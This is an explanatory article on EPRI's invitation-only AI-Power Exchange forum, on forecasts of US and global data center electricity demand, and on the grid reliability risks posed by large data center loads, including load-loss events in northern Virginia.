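# EPRI's AI-Power Exchange and the electricity demand of AI

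## What is the AI-Power Exchange, and who runs it?

The AI-Power Exchange (APEX) is an invitation-only forum on the electricity demand of artificial intelligence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organization that works with electricity companies, launched it on November 3, 2026. EPRI invites senior people from regulators, national laboratories, governments, finance and philanthropy to compare what they know about supplying AI with power while keeping the grid reliable and electricity affordable.

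EPRI wants its members to use APEX to exchange research and experience. Nobody buys or sells electricity on it. The name can mislead because power exchanges are usually electricity markets. The Korea Power Exchange, for instance, runs the wholesale market in which South Korean generators sell their output.

AI's electricity demand comes from data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train AI models and then run them for users. Data centers also store files and serve web pages, as they did long before the AI boom, and many published figures count all of this work together. EPRI (2026) used this broad count when it estimated that data centers consumed 4–5% of US electricity in 2024. Planners worry less about that share than about growth and concentration, because a single new site can need as much power as a city. Its owner may want that power within two or three years,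 while a new high-voltage line can take a decade.

### What EPRI says the forum is for

The fullest public account of the forum is the project's own web page, EPRI's *APEX*. *APEX* argues that technology companies' race to build the most capable models is pushing up electricity demand faster than anyone can expand the grid. Regulators, policymakers, research institutions and international organizations all face the resulting problems at once, but they work mostly without one another's help, so they repeat work and make mistakes that others have already made. Sharing findings early through a forum should spare them some of that. EPRI calls this role a "force multiplier".

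That argument makes several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Checking whether AI's electricity demand is growing faster than the grid can supply requires estimates of how much load is coming, where, and how soon. EPRI also says that data centers are changing how engineers plan power systems, which anyone can check against planners' rules and forecasts. EPRI's page gives no figures for either claim.

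EPRI also believes that countries and companies are writing their AI governance frameworks in isolation, sometimes in ways that hold back innovation and make them less competitive. This view is contestable, since a rule that slows down a data center may protect other customers' electricity bills or supply. It matters because EPRI is inviting the people who write such rules to join APEX. EPRI presents the forum as a place for neutral exchange, but also wants it to speed up the industry's adoption of new technology and practices.

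EPRI wants APEX to work at the intersection of AI use cases, power system constraints and regulatory alignment, but it doesn't define these terms. "AI use cases" could mean everything people do with AI, since different uses load the grid differently. A company may be able to pause the training of a model for an hour, but it has to answer users' questions when they ask them. The phrase could equally mean uses of AI inside the power industry, such as forecasting demand or inspecting equipment, and EPRI works on both subjects.

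Power system constraints are physical limits, such as too few power plants for the worst hours of the year, lines that cannot carry more power, and transformers with long delivery times. Regulatory alignment is the vaguest of the three. It might mean that regulators in different places adopt similar rules for similar customers, so that a developer does not face different requirements in Ohio and Ontario. It might also mean adapting the rules to the speed at which AI companies want to build. EPRI's wording allows both meanings, and a regulator could support the first but oppose the second.

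EPRI says that participating organizations make their own decisions, based on evidence and for the public good. It mentions no votes, common standards or commitments that members would have to carry out within their own organizations. APEX can therefore affect the grid only through what senior people at bodies that already hold authority choose to do with what they learn.

### Who is invited, and what EPRI has not spelled out

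EPRI describes the membership in two slightly different ways on the page. One description lists regulators, national laboratories, government, finance, non-governmental and philanthropic bodies, and "other public benefit organizations". The other adds universities and leaves out finance and non-governmental bodies, although it includes climate finance among the members' fields of expertise. It is also unclear whether members are people or institutions, because EPRI refers to participating organizations in one place and to leading thinkers, whose profiles visitors can browse, in another.

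Neither description mentions technology companies or utilities (the companies that deliver electricity), even though many of both take part in the two technical programs that EPRI presents alongside APEX. EPRI began one of them, DCFlex, in October 2024 to test at working data centers whether they can adjust their demand to help the grid (EPRI, 2026). The other, the Open Power AI Consortium (OPAI), develops AI tools for the power industry.

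Flex MOSAIC, a scheme that grew out of DCFlex, illustrates the difference in participants. When EPRI launched it in March 2026, the participants it named included Google, Meta and the chip designer NVIDIA, as well as Southern Company, Portland General Electric and other utilities. OPAI has a similar mix. *EPRI, NVIDIA and Collaborators Launch Open Power AI Consortium*, an article by Spieler on NVIDIA's blog, describes its participants as energy companies, technology companies and researchers. According to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium*, the work includes applying AI to members' proprietary data.

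Plausibly, the companies run experiments in DCFlex and OPAI while public bodies and funders discuss the results in APEX, though EPRI has not said so. The separation is incomplete, because Flex MOSAIC included both the bank ING and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid. EPRI may also have invited company executives to APEX under another category, even though they have none of their own. Only a list of names would show whether it did.

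By early December 2026, searches for such a list and for EPRI's announcement of the launch had found nothing readable. In its description of the forum, EPRI does not name a chair, say how often members meet, set out an agenda or promise a report. It also does not say how it chooses whom to invite, whether members pay to belong or whether outsiders will be able to read a record of the discussions. EPRI may have answered some of these questions elsewhere. A month-old forum would not be expected to have results, but an organizer normally settles the agenda and method of selection before sending the first invitations.

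EPRI lists eight newsletters and thirteen reports, summaries and discussion papers on the site, all from the two technical programs. It labels none of them as APEX's own work, but they give some idea of what EPRI wants members to read. Eight of the thirteen come under DCFlex, including EPRI's 2026 scenarios of data center demand, a study of how developers deal with local communities, and a paper called *Win-Win* on whether new demand could lower average retail prices. The five OPAI papers cover subjects from whether utilities are ready to use AI to whether quantum computers might replace today's AI hardware.

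Everything on the list is EPRI's own research, so a regulator would have to look elsewhere for a consumer advocate's case against *Win-Win* or a demand forecast from an organization with no members in the power industry.

### The organization behind it

A blackout on November 9, 1965 was a large part of the reason EPRI was founded. It began when a protective relay, which disconnects a line when the current passes a set level, disconnected one of the lines leaving a hydroelectric station in Ontario. The power shifted to neighboring lines, their relays disconnected them in turn, and within minutes the failure had spread across the northeastern United States. About 30 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 13 hours.

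In the aftermath, the utilities formed NERC in 1968, initially as a voluntary council for coordinating reliability. Congress also asked why such a large industry did so little research, and senators considered creating a federal agency to do it. The utilities preferred to fund their own institute, which became EPRI. Its first president was Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles.

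EPRI was founded in 1972. EPRI Europe's *EPRI Partners with Microsoft to Explore AI’s Role in Power Sector Transformation* describes EPRI as an independent non-profit that works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries. EPRI Europe is an Irish company that EPRI's international arm set up in 2019 to do research in Europe. Arshad Mansoor is EPRI's president and chief executive.

EPRI does technical research on questions such as how long a reactor component will last, how a transformer fails, and what happens to a local network when every house on the street charges a car. Outsiders sometimes mistake it for the electricity industry's lobby, a description that in the United States fits the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. EPRI's member companies choose among its research programs and pay for much of the work. Because EPRI now advises regulators,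 it is fair to ask how far this arrangement affects its independence.

Bringing people together is a large part of EPRI's ordinary work. EPRI Europe described grid operators comparing difficulties over working breakfasts and researchers arguing about new approaches at EPRI's 2026 European workshop week. Most participants were engineers and managers from the industry. With APEX, EPRI is trying the same method with a different group, many of whom oversee or finance the industry.

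### Power, energy and peak demand

People arguing about AI's electricity use often get the units wrong. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Load is the power that a customer or a whole system draws at a given moment.

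Energy is power multiplied by time. The kettle, left on for an hour, uses 2 kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of 1 gigawatt that never lets up uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours:

1 GW × 8,760 h = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so this is the annual consumption of more than 800,000 homes.

EPRI puts the load of US data centers in 2024 at 21–22 gigawatts and their share of the country's electricity use at 4–5%. If that load is an average over the year, the centers used between 184 and 193 terawatt-hours. The whole country used a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours, so the centers' share was about 4.5%, which agrees with EPRI's figure.

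The check would fail if the gigawatts stood for capacity, the most power the sites could draw. Developers usually announce a project by its capacity, and few sites run at full capacity all the time. A 1-gigawatt campus that averages 70% of its maximum uses 6.1 terawatt-hours a year instead of the 8.76 it would use at full capacity. Multiplying the total announced gigawatts by 8.76 will therefore overstate the energy used, even if developers build every project.

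Planners need to know peak demand, the highest load a system reaches, as well as the annual total. Supply has to match demand continuously, and storage is still small compared with total consumption, so a power system must be big enough to meet that peak. In much of the United States, the peak comes on a hot summer afternoon.

A hypothetical region has an average load of 60 gigawatts, a peak load of 100, and 115 gigawatts of power plants. That gives it the 15% margin above peak that its planners want in case of breakdowns or extreme weather. If new data centers draw a steady 10 gigawatts, the region's annual energy use rises by about 17%. The existing plants can meet the new demand in most hours, since on average about 55 gigawatts of capacity was idle before. But the peak rises to 110 gigawatts, and the margin shrinks to less than 5%. The region could then run short if a few plants were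 out of service when demand is near its peak.

In a discussion paper on the APEX site, EPRI defines headroom as the new load a system can take before it needs more central generation, storage or transmission. The hypothetical region has no headroom for a customer that requires full power at every hour, but it may have several gigawatts for one that can cut its use during the few dozen hours of the year when the grid is most strained. The real calculation is more complicated, because plants close for maintenance and a line into one suburb can be full while the region has power to spare.

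### Who does what on the grid

A utility delivers electricity to homes and businesses and bills them for it. In some US states, such as Georgia, one company owns the power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines and the local wires. In others, such as Pennsylvania, separate companies compete to generate the power and the local utility maintains the wires.

The grid operator balances supply and demand from second to second and tells power plants when to run. Across much of North America, the operator is an independent body that owns neither plants nor lines. One example is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which covers territory from Manitoba to Louisiana and also runs a wholesale market where utilities buy power. In most of the US Southeast and large parts of the West, the utilities operate the grid themselves.

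Regulators decide what utilities may build and charge. In the United States, state commissions approve the rates that most customers pay and decide which costs utilities may pass on to them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and approves the reliability standards that NERC writes. Other countries split these duties differently, and many have a single national energy regulator.

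A large data center involves all of these bodies. The developer asks the local utility for, say, 500 megawatts. The utility's engineers, often with the grid operator, study whether the lines and substations can carry the new load and, if not, what would have to be built. The state commission decides how much of the cost of that equipment the data center pays and how much the utility may charge its other customers. If the region also needs new power plants, their owners have to find lenders who believe the data center will still be a customer in twenty years. The industry calls the wait between the developer's request and the first delivery of electricity "time to power."

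The categories EPRI lists for APEX clearly cover two parties to that transaction, the commission and, under finance, the lender. The list does not include the developer, the utility or the grid operator, which together hold most of the details about any given project.

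## How much electricity will AI need?

EPRI set up APEX on the premise that AI's demand for electricity is growing faster than the grid. Consumption statistics can't confirm this directly because they leave out demand that wasn't met. If the grid is falling behind, the signs will be longer waits for connections, canceled projects, companies building their own power plants, and smaller power reserves on the hottest afternoons. Any projection for 2030 therefore relies on guesses about both how much power AI companies will want and how much they will be able to get.

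### EPRI's scenarios for the United States

The projections closest to APEX are in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), which appeared in February. The researchers worked from projects. State by state, they added up the data centers already running, those under construction and those that developers had announced. They then assumed that some fraction of the unfinished ones would be operating by 2030. The three scenarios differ only in those fractions, which come from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026):

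| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centers' share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

Data centers used 177–192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4–5% of US electricity. In 2030 they would use about 380 terawatt-hours in the Low scenario or 790 in the High one, equal to a constant load of about 43 or 90 gigawatts. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, 45 and 94 gigawatts. Total US electricity use would grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, compared with 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024.

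*Powering Intelligence*, a short brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same work, puts the nominal capacity of the computing equipment at 35–44 gigawatts in 2024 and 56–132 gigawatts in 2030. In the Low scenario, capacity grows by only about 40% from the middle of the 2024 range, yet electricity use doubles. EPRI must therefore expect each gigawatt of equipment to draw much more power on average than it does now. That is plausible, since AI servers tend to be used more heavily than ordinary ones, but it means that the result depends on how companies run their machines as well as on how many data centers they finish.

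Data centers' share of electricity use also varies widely between states. They already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects 41–59% by 2030 (Blanford and colleagues give 39–57%). In the Medium scenario, seven more states pass 20%: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Some of these have small populations and use little electricity, so a few campuses can change the state's total. Developers are moving beyond the older clusters in search of power, land and quick permits. Blanford and colleagues also see new capacity emerging in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, which had little before.

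These figures include cryptocurrency mines, and EPRI attributes only 15–25% of current data center electricity to AI. That is between 27 and 48 terawatt-hours a year, or around 1% of US electricity. AI matters to planners because it accounts for much of the expected growth.

### The world's data centers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy policy, makes the most widely quoted global projections. Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026, its annual *World Energy Outlook* raised the 2030 projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will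 rise by 70% by 2030*. The higher figure comes from a scenario in which governments carry out their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

The increase converts to constant load in the same way as before:

1,000 TWh − 485 TWh = 515 TWh

515 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 0.059 TW = 59 GW

This is the output of about 59 large nuclear reactors running continuously, excluding any reserve margin. To reach 1,000 terawatt-hours, consumption has to grow by just under 16% a year, a little slower than in 2025.

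Most of the growth in global electricity demand will come from outside data centers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts global consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 30,700 in 2027. On these figures, other uses, such as factories, air conditioners and electric cars, will add about four times as much demand in two years as data centers will add in five. But data center demand is far more concentrated. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an IEA count of 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If companies finished them all and ran them at an average of 70% of capacity, the sites would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the projected five-year increase in data center demand.

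*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides from June, shows electricity consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030 at data centers built for AI and rising by about 40% at conventional ones. These growth rates fit the IEA's totals of 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in 2030 only if the AI sites go from roughly 170 to 510 terawatt-hours. They would then account for nearly three quarters of the increase. The IEA's measure covers all electricity used at data centers built for AI, whatever the task, while EPRI's counts AI work wherever it runs.

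The IEA kept its central projection close to the one it made in 2025, even though the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centers, and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. It did so because spending more can't quickly relieve supply shortages. A buyer waits two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Chipmaking also faces shortages, especially of the fast memory that AI chips need, which the IEA expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

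These waits are the best evidence for EPRI's premise. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) had already reported that developers wanted connections within one to two years, far sooner than utilities can plan and build major grid infrastructure. Some developers in the United States now plan to generate their own power from gas on site. This is expensive because a reliable private supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, according to the IEA. Most of these developers would prefer a grid connection. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the projects. The turbine shortage is delaying these projects too.

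The same shortage casts doubt on EPRI's High scenario. Blanford and colleagues calculate that meeting that much demand under current policies would require companies to build gas plants at more than twice the recent rate. They warn that supply chains and permits could keep construction below what their model assumes.

### The power needed to train one model

Annual totals don't help a utility that receives a request for several gigawatts at a single site. The largest requests are for training, in which a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published a joint study of how much power training takes.

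According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the largest training runs then drew 100–150 megawatts each. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts. Two years later, Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 at a Memphis site that drew about 150 megawatts at its peak, and the cluster accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand. EPRI and Epoch AI expected one leading run to need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

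Their method rests on three growth rates. The first is the amount of computation in a leading training run, which has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. More efficient hardware does the same computation with less energy, and the study assumes improvements of 33–52% a year. Companies can also let a run go on for longer. A run that takes twice as long needs half the power for the same work, but many runs already exceed 100 days, and a company that waits much longer may find its model out of date on release. The researchers therefore assumed that duration would grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 25–50%. Put together:

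growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

With middling values, this gives 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6, so power demand would multiply by about 2.6 every year, compared with 2.2 historically. Epoch AI estimates that it will multiply by 2.2 to 2.9 a year in the coming years, and that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

The range is wide because small differences in annual growth compound. If demand grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, it multiplies by about 50 over five years; at 2.9 a year, it multiplies by about 200. Both ends of the range imply a starting point of about 80 megawatts, which is below the study's own figure for the largest runs of 2025, so the researchers seem to have extrapolated from the fitted trend rather than from that figure.

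Epoch AI acknowledges two weak points in the forecast. The model assumes that if companies can't make runs longer, they will build bigger clusters, but they might instead let computation grow more slowly. The researchers also did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and Epoch AI doubts that the upper end is feasible by 2030. A company can split one run between several sites, as Google DeepMind has done, so a 4-gigawatt run doesn't necessarily require a single 4-gigawatt connection.

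The study also estimated that AI data centers in the United States had a capacity of 5 gigawatts in 2025 and could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. A rough comparison with EPRI's later scenarios suggests that 50 gigawatts of AI capacity would fit only in the higher ones. In the Low scenario, all US data centers have 56 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2030, and the country already had at least 35 gigawatts in 2024, most of it not for AI. Neither organization appears to have revised the training forecast by early December 2026.

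### Why forecasts differ

A developer planning one data center campus may request power from several utilities and build wherever it gets an answer first, so adding up the utilities' requests counts that campus several times. In Texas, large customers were waiting to connect 63 gigawatts in December 2024, about three quarters of it for data centers. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the highest demand the state had ever recorded, 85 gigawatts.

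Even a request that leads to a finished data center overstates the load. The IEA points out that operators add servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. EPRI likewise advises treating announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not as a forecast of peak demand. Suppose a developer asks three utilities for 1,000 megawatts each but builds only one campus, whose servers peak at 700 megawatts and average 550. Together, the utilities would correctly count 3,000 megawatts of requests, but the average load would be 550 megawatts.

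EPRI reduces this problem by discounting the less certain projects. Another method avoids it by counting chips, since a company can install a chip in only one place. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), an update published in June, starts from expected shipments of computing equipment and estimates how much power each device and its cooling will use. The laboratory's central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, with a range from 521 to 843. The IEA's model also starts from server shipments. However, shipment forecasts extend only a few years ahead and are little help in predicting which town will get the load.

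The laboratory's range is 9.5–15.3% of US electricity, and EPRI's is 9–17%. The top of the laboratory's range is a lower percentage than EPRI's but more energy, at 843 terawatt-hours against 790. This is because the laboratory's figures imply that the whole country will use about 5,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, while EPRI's imply between 4,200 and 4,700. Terawatt-hours are therefore a better basis than percentages for comparing forecasts of data center demand.

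The laboratory also changed its assumptions one at a time. More shipments of AI chips raised the 2030 estimate by 15 terawatt-hours, and fewer installations of equipment lowered it by 71. Assuming that AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner lowered it by 59, because fewer would be running at any moment. The largest change was an increase of 133, from assuming that AI servers are busier and draw more power while idle. Operators publish little about how busy their servers are, and the IEA has asked for more systematic disclosure. APEX's list of invited groups does not include the companies that could provide it.

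Efficiency gains make AI's electricity demand harder to forecast beyond the next few years. The IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centers consume. But people also give AI much heavier work. Making a video, or having an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own) write and test a program, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. Cheaper computing encourages more of this heavier work. If the average task becomes ten times as demanding, a tenfold gain in efficiency saves nothing overall. EPRI expects that efficiency may not fully offset growth in the near term.

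Power demand from training and from everyday use also depends on different factors. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 AI's power was split about equally among training, experiments and answering users. A few companies decide how much to train, and they depend on investors because they can no longer fund the spending themselves. A loss of investor confidence could quickly delay a large training site. Everyday use depends on how many people and businesses find AI worth paying for, and companies can spread it over many smaller sites. Forecasters who agree on the national total could therefore disagree about whether Louisiana needs a new power plant if they expect a different split between training and everyday use.

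### Have forecasts been too high or too low?

Planners have good grounds to discount most of what developers announce. In 1999 *Forbes* published a prediction that half of the US grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade, but a quarter of a century later data centers use 4–5% of the country's electricity. Regulated utilities have a reason to believe high forecasts, because they earn a return on what they build. In Texas, the new customers waiting to connect would need nearly three times the state's record demand, and the state cannot plausibly connect them all within a few years. Shortages of turbines and memory chips, investors' doubts about profits and local opposition to new sites are further reasons for caution.

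The opposite case rests on how cautious forecasts have fared. In May 2024, EPRI expected data centers to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to S&P Global (2024). Less than two years later, its Low scenario was 9%, close to the top of the earlier range. In an earlier outlook, the IEA described its projections as "bound to be tentative" and allowed for growth by 2030 to vary by as much as 170 terawatt-hours, according to Latitude Media. Consumption rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone.

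Part of EPRI's revision, however, corrects a low estimate of past demand. According to a post on Energy Central, EPRI's highest scenario in 2024 rose from about 152 terawatt-hours in 2023 to 403 in 2030. Later work estimated that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, or about 176 terawatt-hours, so EPRI's starting point was about 14% too low. This may also explain why EPRI describes the new range as 60% higher when both ends have nearly doubled. Scaling the old scenarios up to the corrected starting point leaves an increase of 60–70%. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to projects that developers have announced or begun since the 2024 scenarios, and it will be some years before anyone knows how many of them will operate as planned.

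Berkeley Lab's forecasts have been steadier. In 2024 it projected that data centers would use 6.7–12.0% of US electricity in 2028. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts the current share at roughly 4.5%. A smooth rise from there to the lab's new central estimate of 11.8% in 2030 would put the share at 7–8% in 2028, in the lower part of the earlier range. New forecasts therefore do not always exceed earlier ones. The IEA's projections have also held up, though over a short period. It found that the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with what it had projected.

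The forecasts that start from hardware have needed less correction than EPRI's 2024 forecast, whose highest scenario amounts to steady growth of about 15% a year from 2023. EPRI's 2026 scenarios start from individual projects instead. It is too early to check how well that method works, so for now Berkeley Lab's range deserves more weight for the United States. EPRI's High scenario is possible, but it would require the power industry to build faster than it has in recent years.

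Forecasts differ most on AI itself. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA projects that it will triple by 2030, which means growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. EPRI and Epoch AI thought US capacity could go from 5 to 50 gigawatts in five years, which would require average growth of 58% a year. The IEA expects a slowdown largely because grid connections, turbines and chips are scarce. If these shortages do slow growth, moderate consumption in 2030 would be consistent with EPRI's premise, since companies would have wanted more power than they could get. If consumption is moderate because AI became more efficient or investors stopped funding it, the premise would have been wrong. To tell these cases apart, planners need to know how many projects were ready to run and waiting for power.

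## How can AI data centers make the grid less reliable?

If a region connects data centers faster than it adds power plants and lines, it may not have enough electricity on the days when supply is tightest. Data centers can also disturb a grid that has plenty of power, because thousands of megawatts of their load can disappear within a minute. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026), written for EPRI, lists six risks. One is a shortage of generation and transmission, and the other five come from changes in load: momentary drops, longer losses, ramps over minutes, swings over seconds, and faster oscillations.

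### Running short of power

Resource adequacy is a power system's ability to meet demand at nearly all times. The usual target in North America is a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. To check whether a system meets this target, planners simulate many years of weather, demand and plant breakdowns, and count the days when supply falls short.

The risk of a shortage rises much faster than demand. Suppose the hypothetical region with a peak of 100 gigawatts gets its 115 gigawatts of supply from 23 plants of 5 gigawatts each, and each plant independently has a 5% chance of being out of service at the peak. The region runs short if four or more plants are out, and the chance of that is 2.6%. If data centers raise the peak to 110 gigawatts, two or more outages would cause a shortage, and the chance rises to 32%. A 10% increase in demand therefore makes a shortage about twelve times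 as likely. Real regions have smaller plants and can import power, but their risk also climbs steeply as the margin shrinks.

A region could keep its margin by building plants and lines as fast as developers build data centers, but US line construction has slowed. Companies added about 1,700 miles of new high-voltage line a year from 2010 to 2014 and only 350 miles a year from 2020 to 2023, according to *EPRI's Headroom Framework* (Manjuré, 2026). Spending still passed $30 billion in 2024, up from about $20 billion a decade earlier, but more than 90% of the money went into refurbishment and incremental reliability work.

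NERC's latest ten-year assessment, published in January 2026, projects that North America's summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts, 69% more than the previous edition projected, POWER Magazine reported. It projects that the winter peak will grow by 245 gigawatts. New data centers account for most of the projected growth in demand, according to Energy Connects' *Half of Americans at High Risk of Power Shortfalls Amid AI Boom*. If they also account for most of the growth in the summer peak, they will add more than 112 gigawatts to it.

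NERC rates a region as high risk when its planned resources would leave larger shortfalls than the adequacy target allows. A map in POWER Magazine shows six such regions between 2026 and 2030: most of Texas, the Northwest, the Great Basin, an area centered on Tennessee, and the territories of the Midcontinent grid operator and of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. Regions at elevated risk meet the normal target but could run short of power in extreme weather. More than 200 million people live in regions at elevated or high risk.

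NERC based this assessment on industry projections from mid-2025, so it may include some of the duplicate and speculative requests that inflate other forecasts. NERC's seasonal assessments, which look only a few months ahead, show less risk. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reported that NERC saw no high-risk region for the summer of 2026.

NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions in the winter of 2026–27 but again puts none at high risk, Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*. Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk. New England could run short of natural gas for its power plants, and parts of the central United States have too little transmission. More power plants alone would not solve the gas and transmission problems.

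Before the winter of 2025/26, NERC expected peak demand to rise by 20 gigawatts and the resources to meet it by only 9.4 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. Operators still avoided planned blackouts during the bitter cold of early 2026. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) attributes this to better preparation and transfers of power between regions.

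In July, PJM's demand reached a record 168,158 megawatts, according to ReliabilityFirst, the body that oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory. The previous record, from August 2006, was only 1.5% lower. On the day of the new record, PJM (2026) called for about 6,113 megawatts of reductions from customers who had agreed to cut their use in such conditions.

These results can't be used to judge NERC's ten-year warning, because it is mostly about unfinished data centers. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026), NERC's chief executive says that demand is growing faster than supply, even though many measures of the grid's daily operation are improving. Operators still have enough power to get through severe weather, but they have less to spare for the next few years of growth. Data centers would help if they cut their demand when the grid is most strained.

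### How a short circuit can disconnect a data center

Extra power plants do little to prevent a disturbance that begins with a fault, such as a short circuit or a broken wire. Current rushes into the fault, and the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line, usually within a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Many faults clear by themselves, such as when a branch falls off a wire, so the breakers close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes the voltage to dip again.

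A voltage disturbance that makes the lights flicker in a house can cause a data center to switch to its uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries with electronic controls. The UPS takes over as soon as the voltage leaves a permitted range, which operators often take from a curve published by the Information Technology Industry Council. The curve shows how long computing equipment can withstand a voltage change of a given size. It protects equipment inside the building, but the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit association of power engineers, points out that it isn't meant to keep the building connected to the grid.

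After a single short voltage dip, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can return the servers to grid power. But some controllers transfer the building to its backup generators after three dips within a minute, and it stays on them until staff switch it back. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* that a site can also cut its use of grid power when the UPS works as intended, because the cooling fails, protective devices inside the building trip, or the return to grid power takes too long.

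The grid can easily absorb the loss of one data center, but problems arise when dozens of large ones close together have similar settings and all disconnect at once in response to the same voltage dip. Planners have traditionally assumed that most customers stay connected through a fault, which was reasonable when load consisted of millions of different motors, lamps and heaters spread over a wide area.

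Losing load suddenly raises the grid's frequency. The turbines in power plants are still receiving as much steam, gas or water as a moment before, but customers are taking less electricity from the generators. The surplus energy makes the generators spin faster, and their speed sets the frequency, normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America. The initial rate of increase is:

rise in frequency per second = 60 Hz × lost load ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

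If a hypothetical grid with 300 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 3 gigawatts of load, its frequency rises by 0.3 hertz per second. On a grid with five times as much stored energy, the frequency rises by 0.06 hertz per second. Automatic controls then reduce the turbines' output within seconds. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is far smaller than the one that covers the eastern half of the continent, so the same loss would raise its frequency faster.

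Voltage also rises when data centers suddenly disconnect. A heavily loaded line loses voltage along its length, so utilities install capacitors near large customers to raise it. When the load disappears, most of the voltage drop disappears too, but the capacitors stay connected and push the voltage too high. This can cause more data centers to disconnect. Large deviations can also damage equipment and force generators off the grid, so a surplus of power could turn into a shortage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) describes this as a potential cascade.

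### The losses in Virginia and Texas

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line there, and repeated attempts to restore the line produced six faults, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. On the third voltage dip, about 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Frequency reached 60.047 hertz and voltage rose to 7% above normal, but the grid remained stable. After investigators spoke to the data centers' owners, NERC's *Incident Review* traced the loss to the data centers' own protection and controls. On February 17, 2025, the same area lost a similar amount of load.

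*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, describes the third large event, on July 22, 2026, and includes preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. One of two wires in a bundle pulled free of the sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused the sleeve to overheat. The line's protection worked as designed and cleared each fault within two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second.

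Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts nevertheless switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts followed. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss it has experienced. It is still unclear when the second group switched. According to Dominion's log, it did so more than a minute after the first, but in PJM's measurements almost all of the drop in load came before then.

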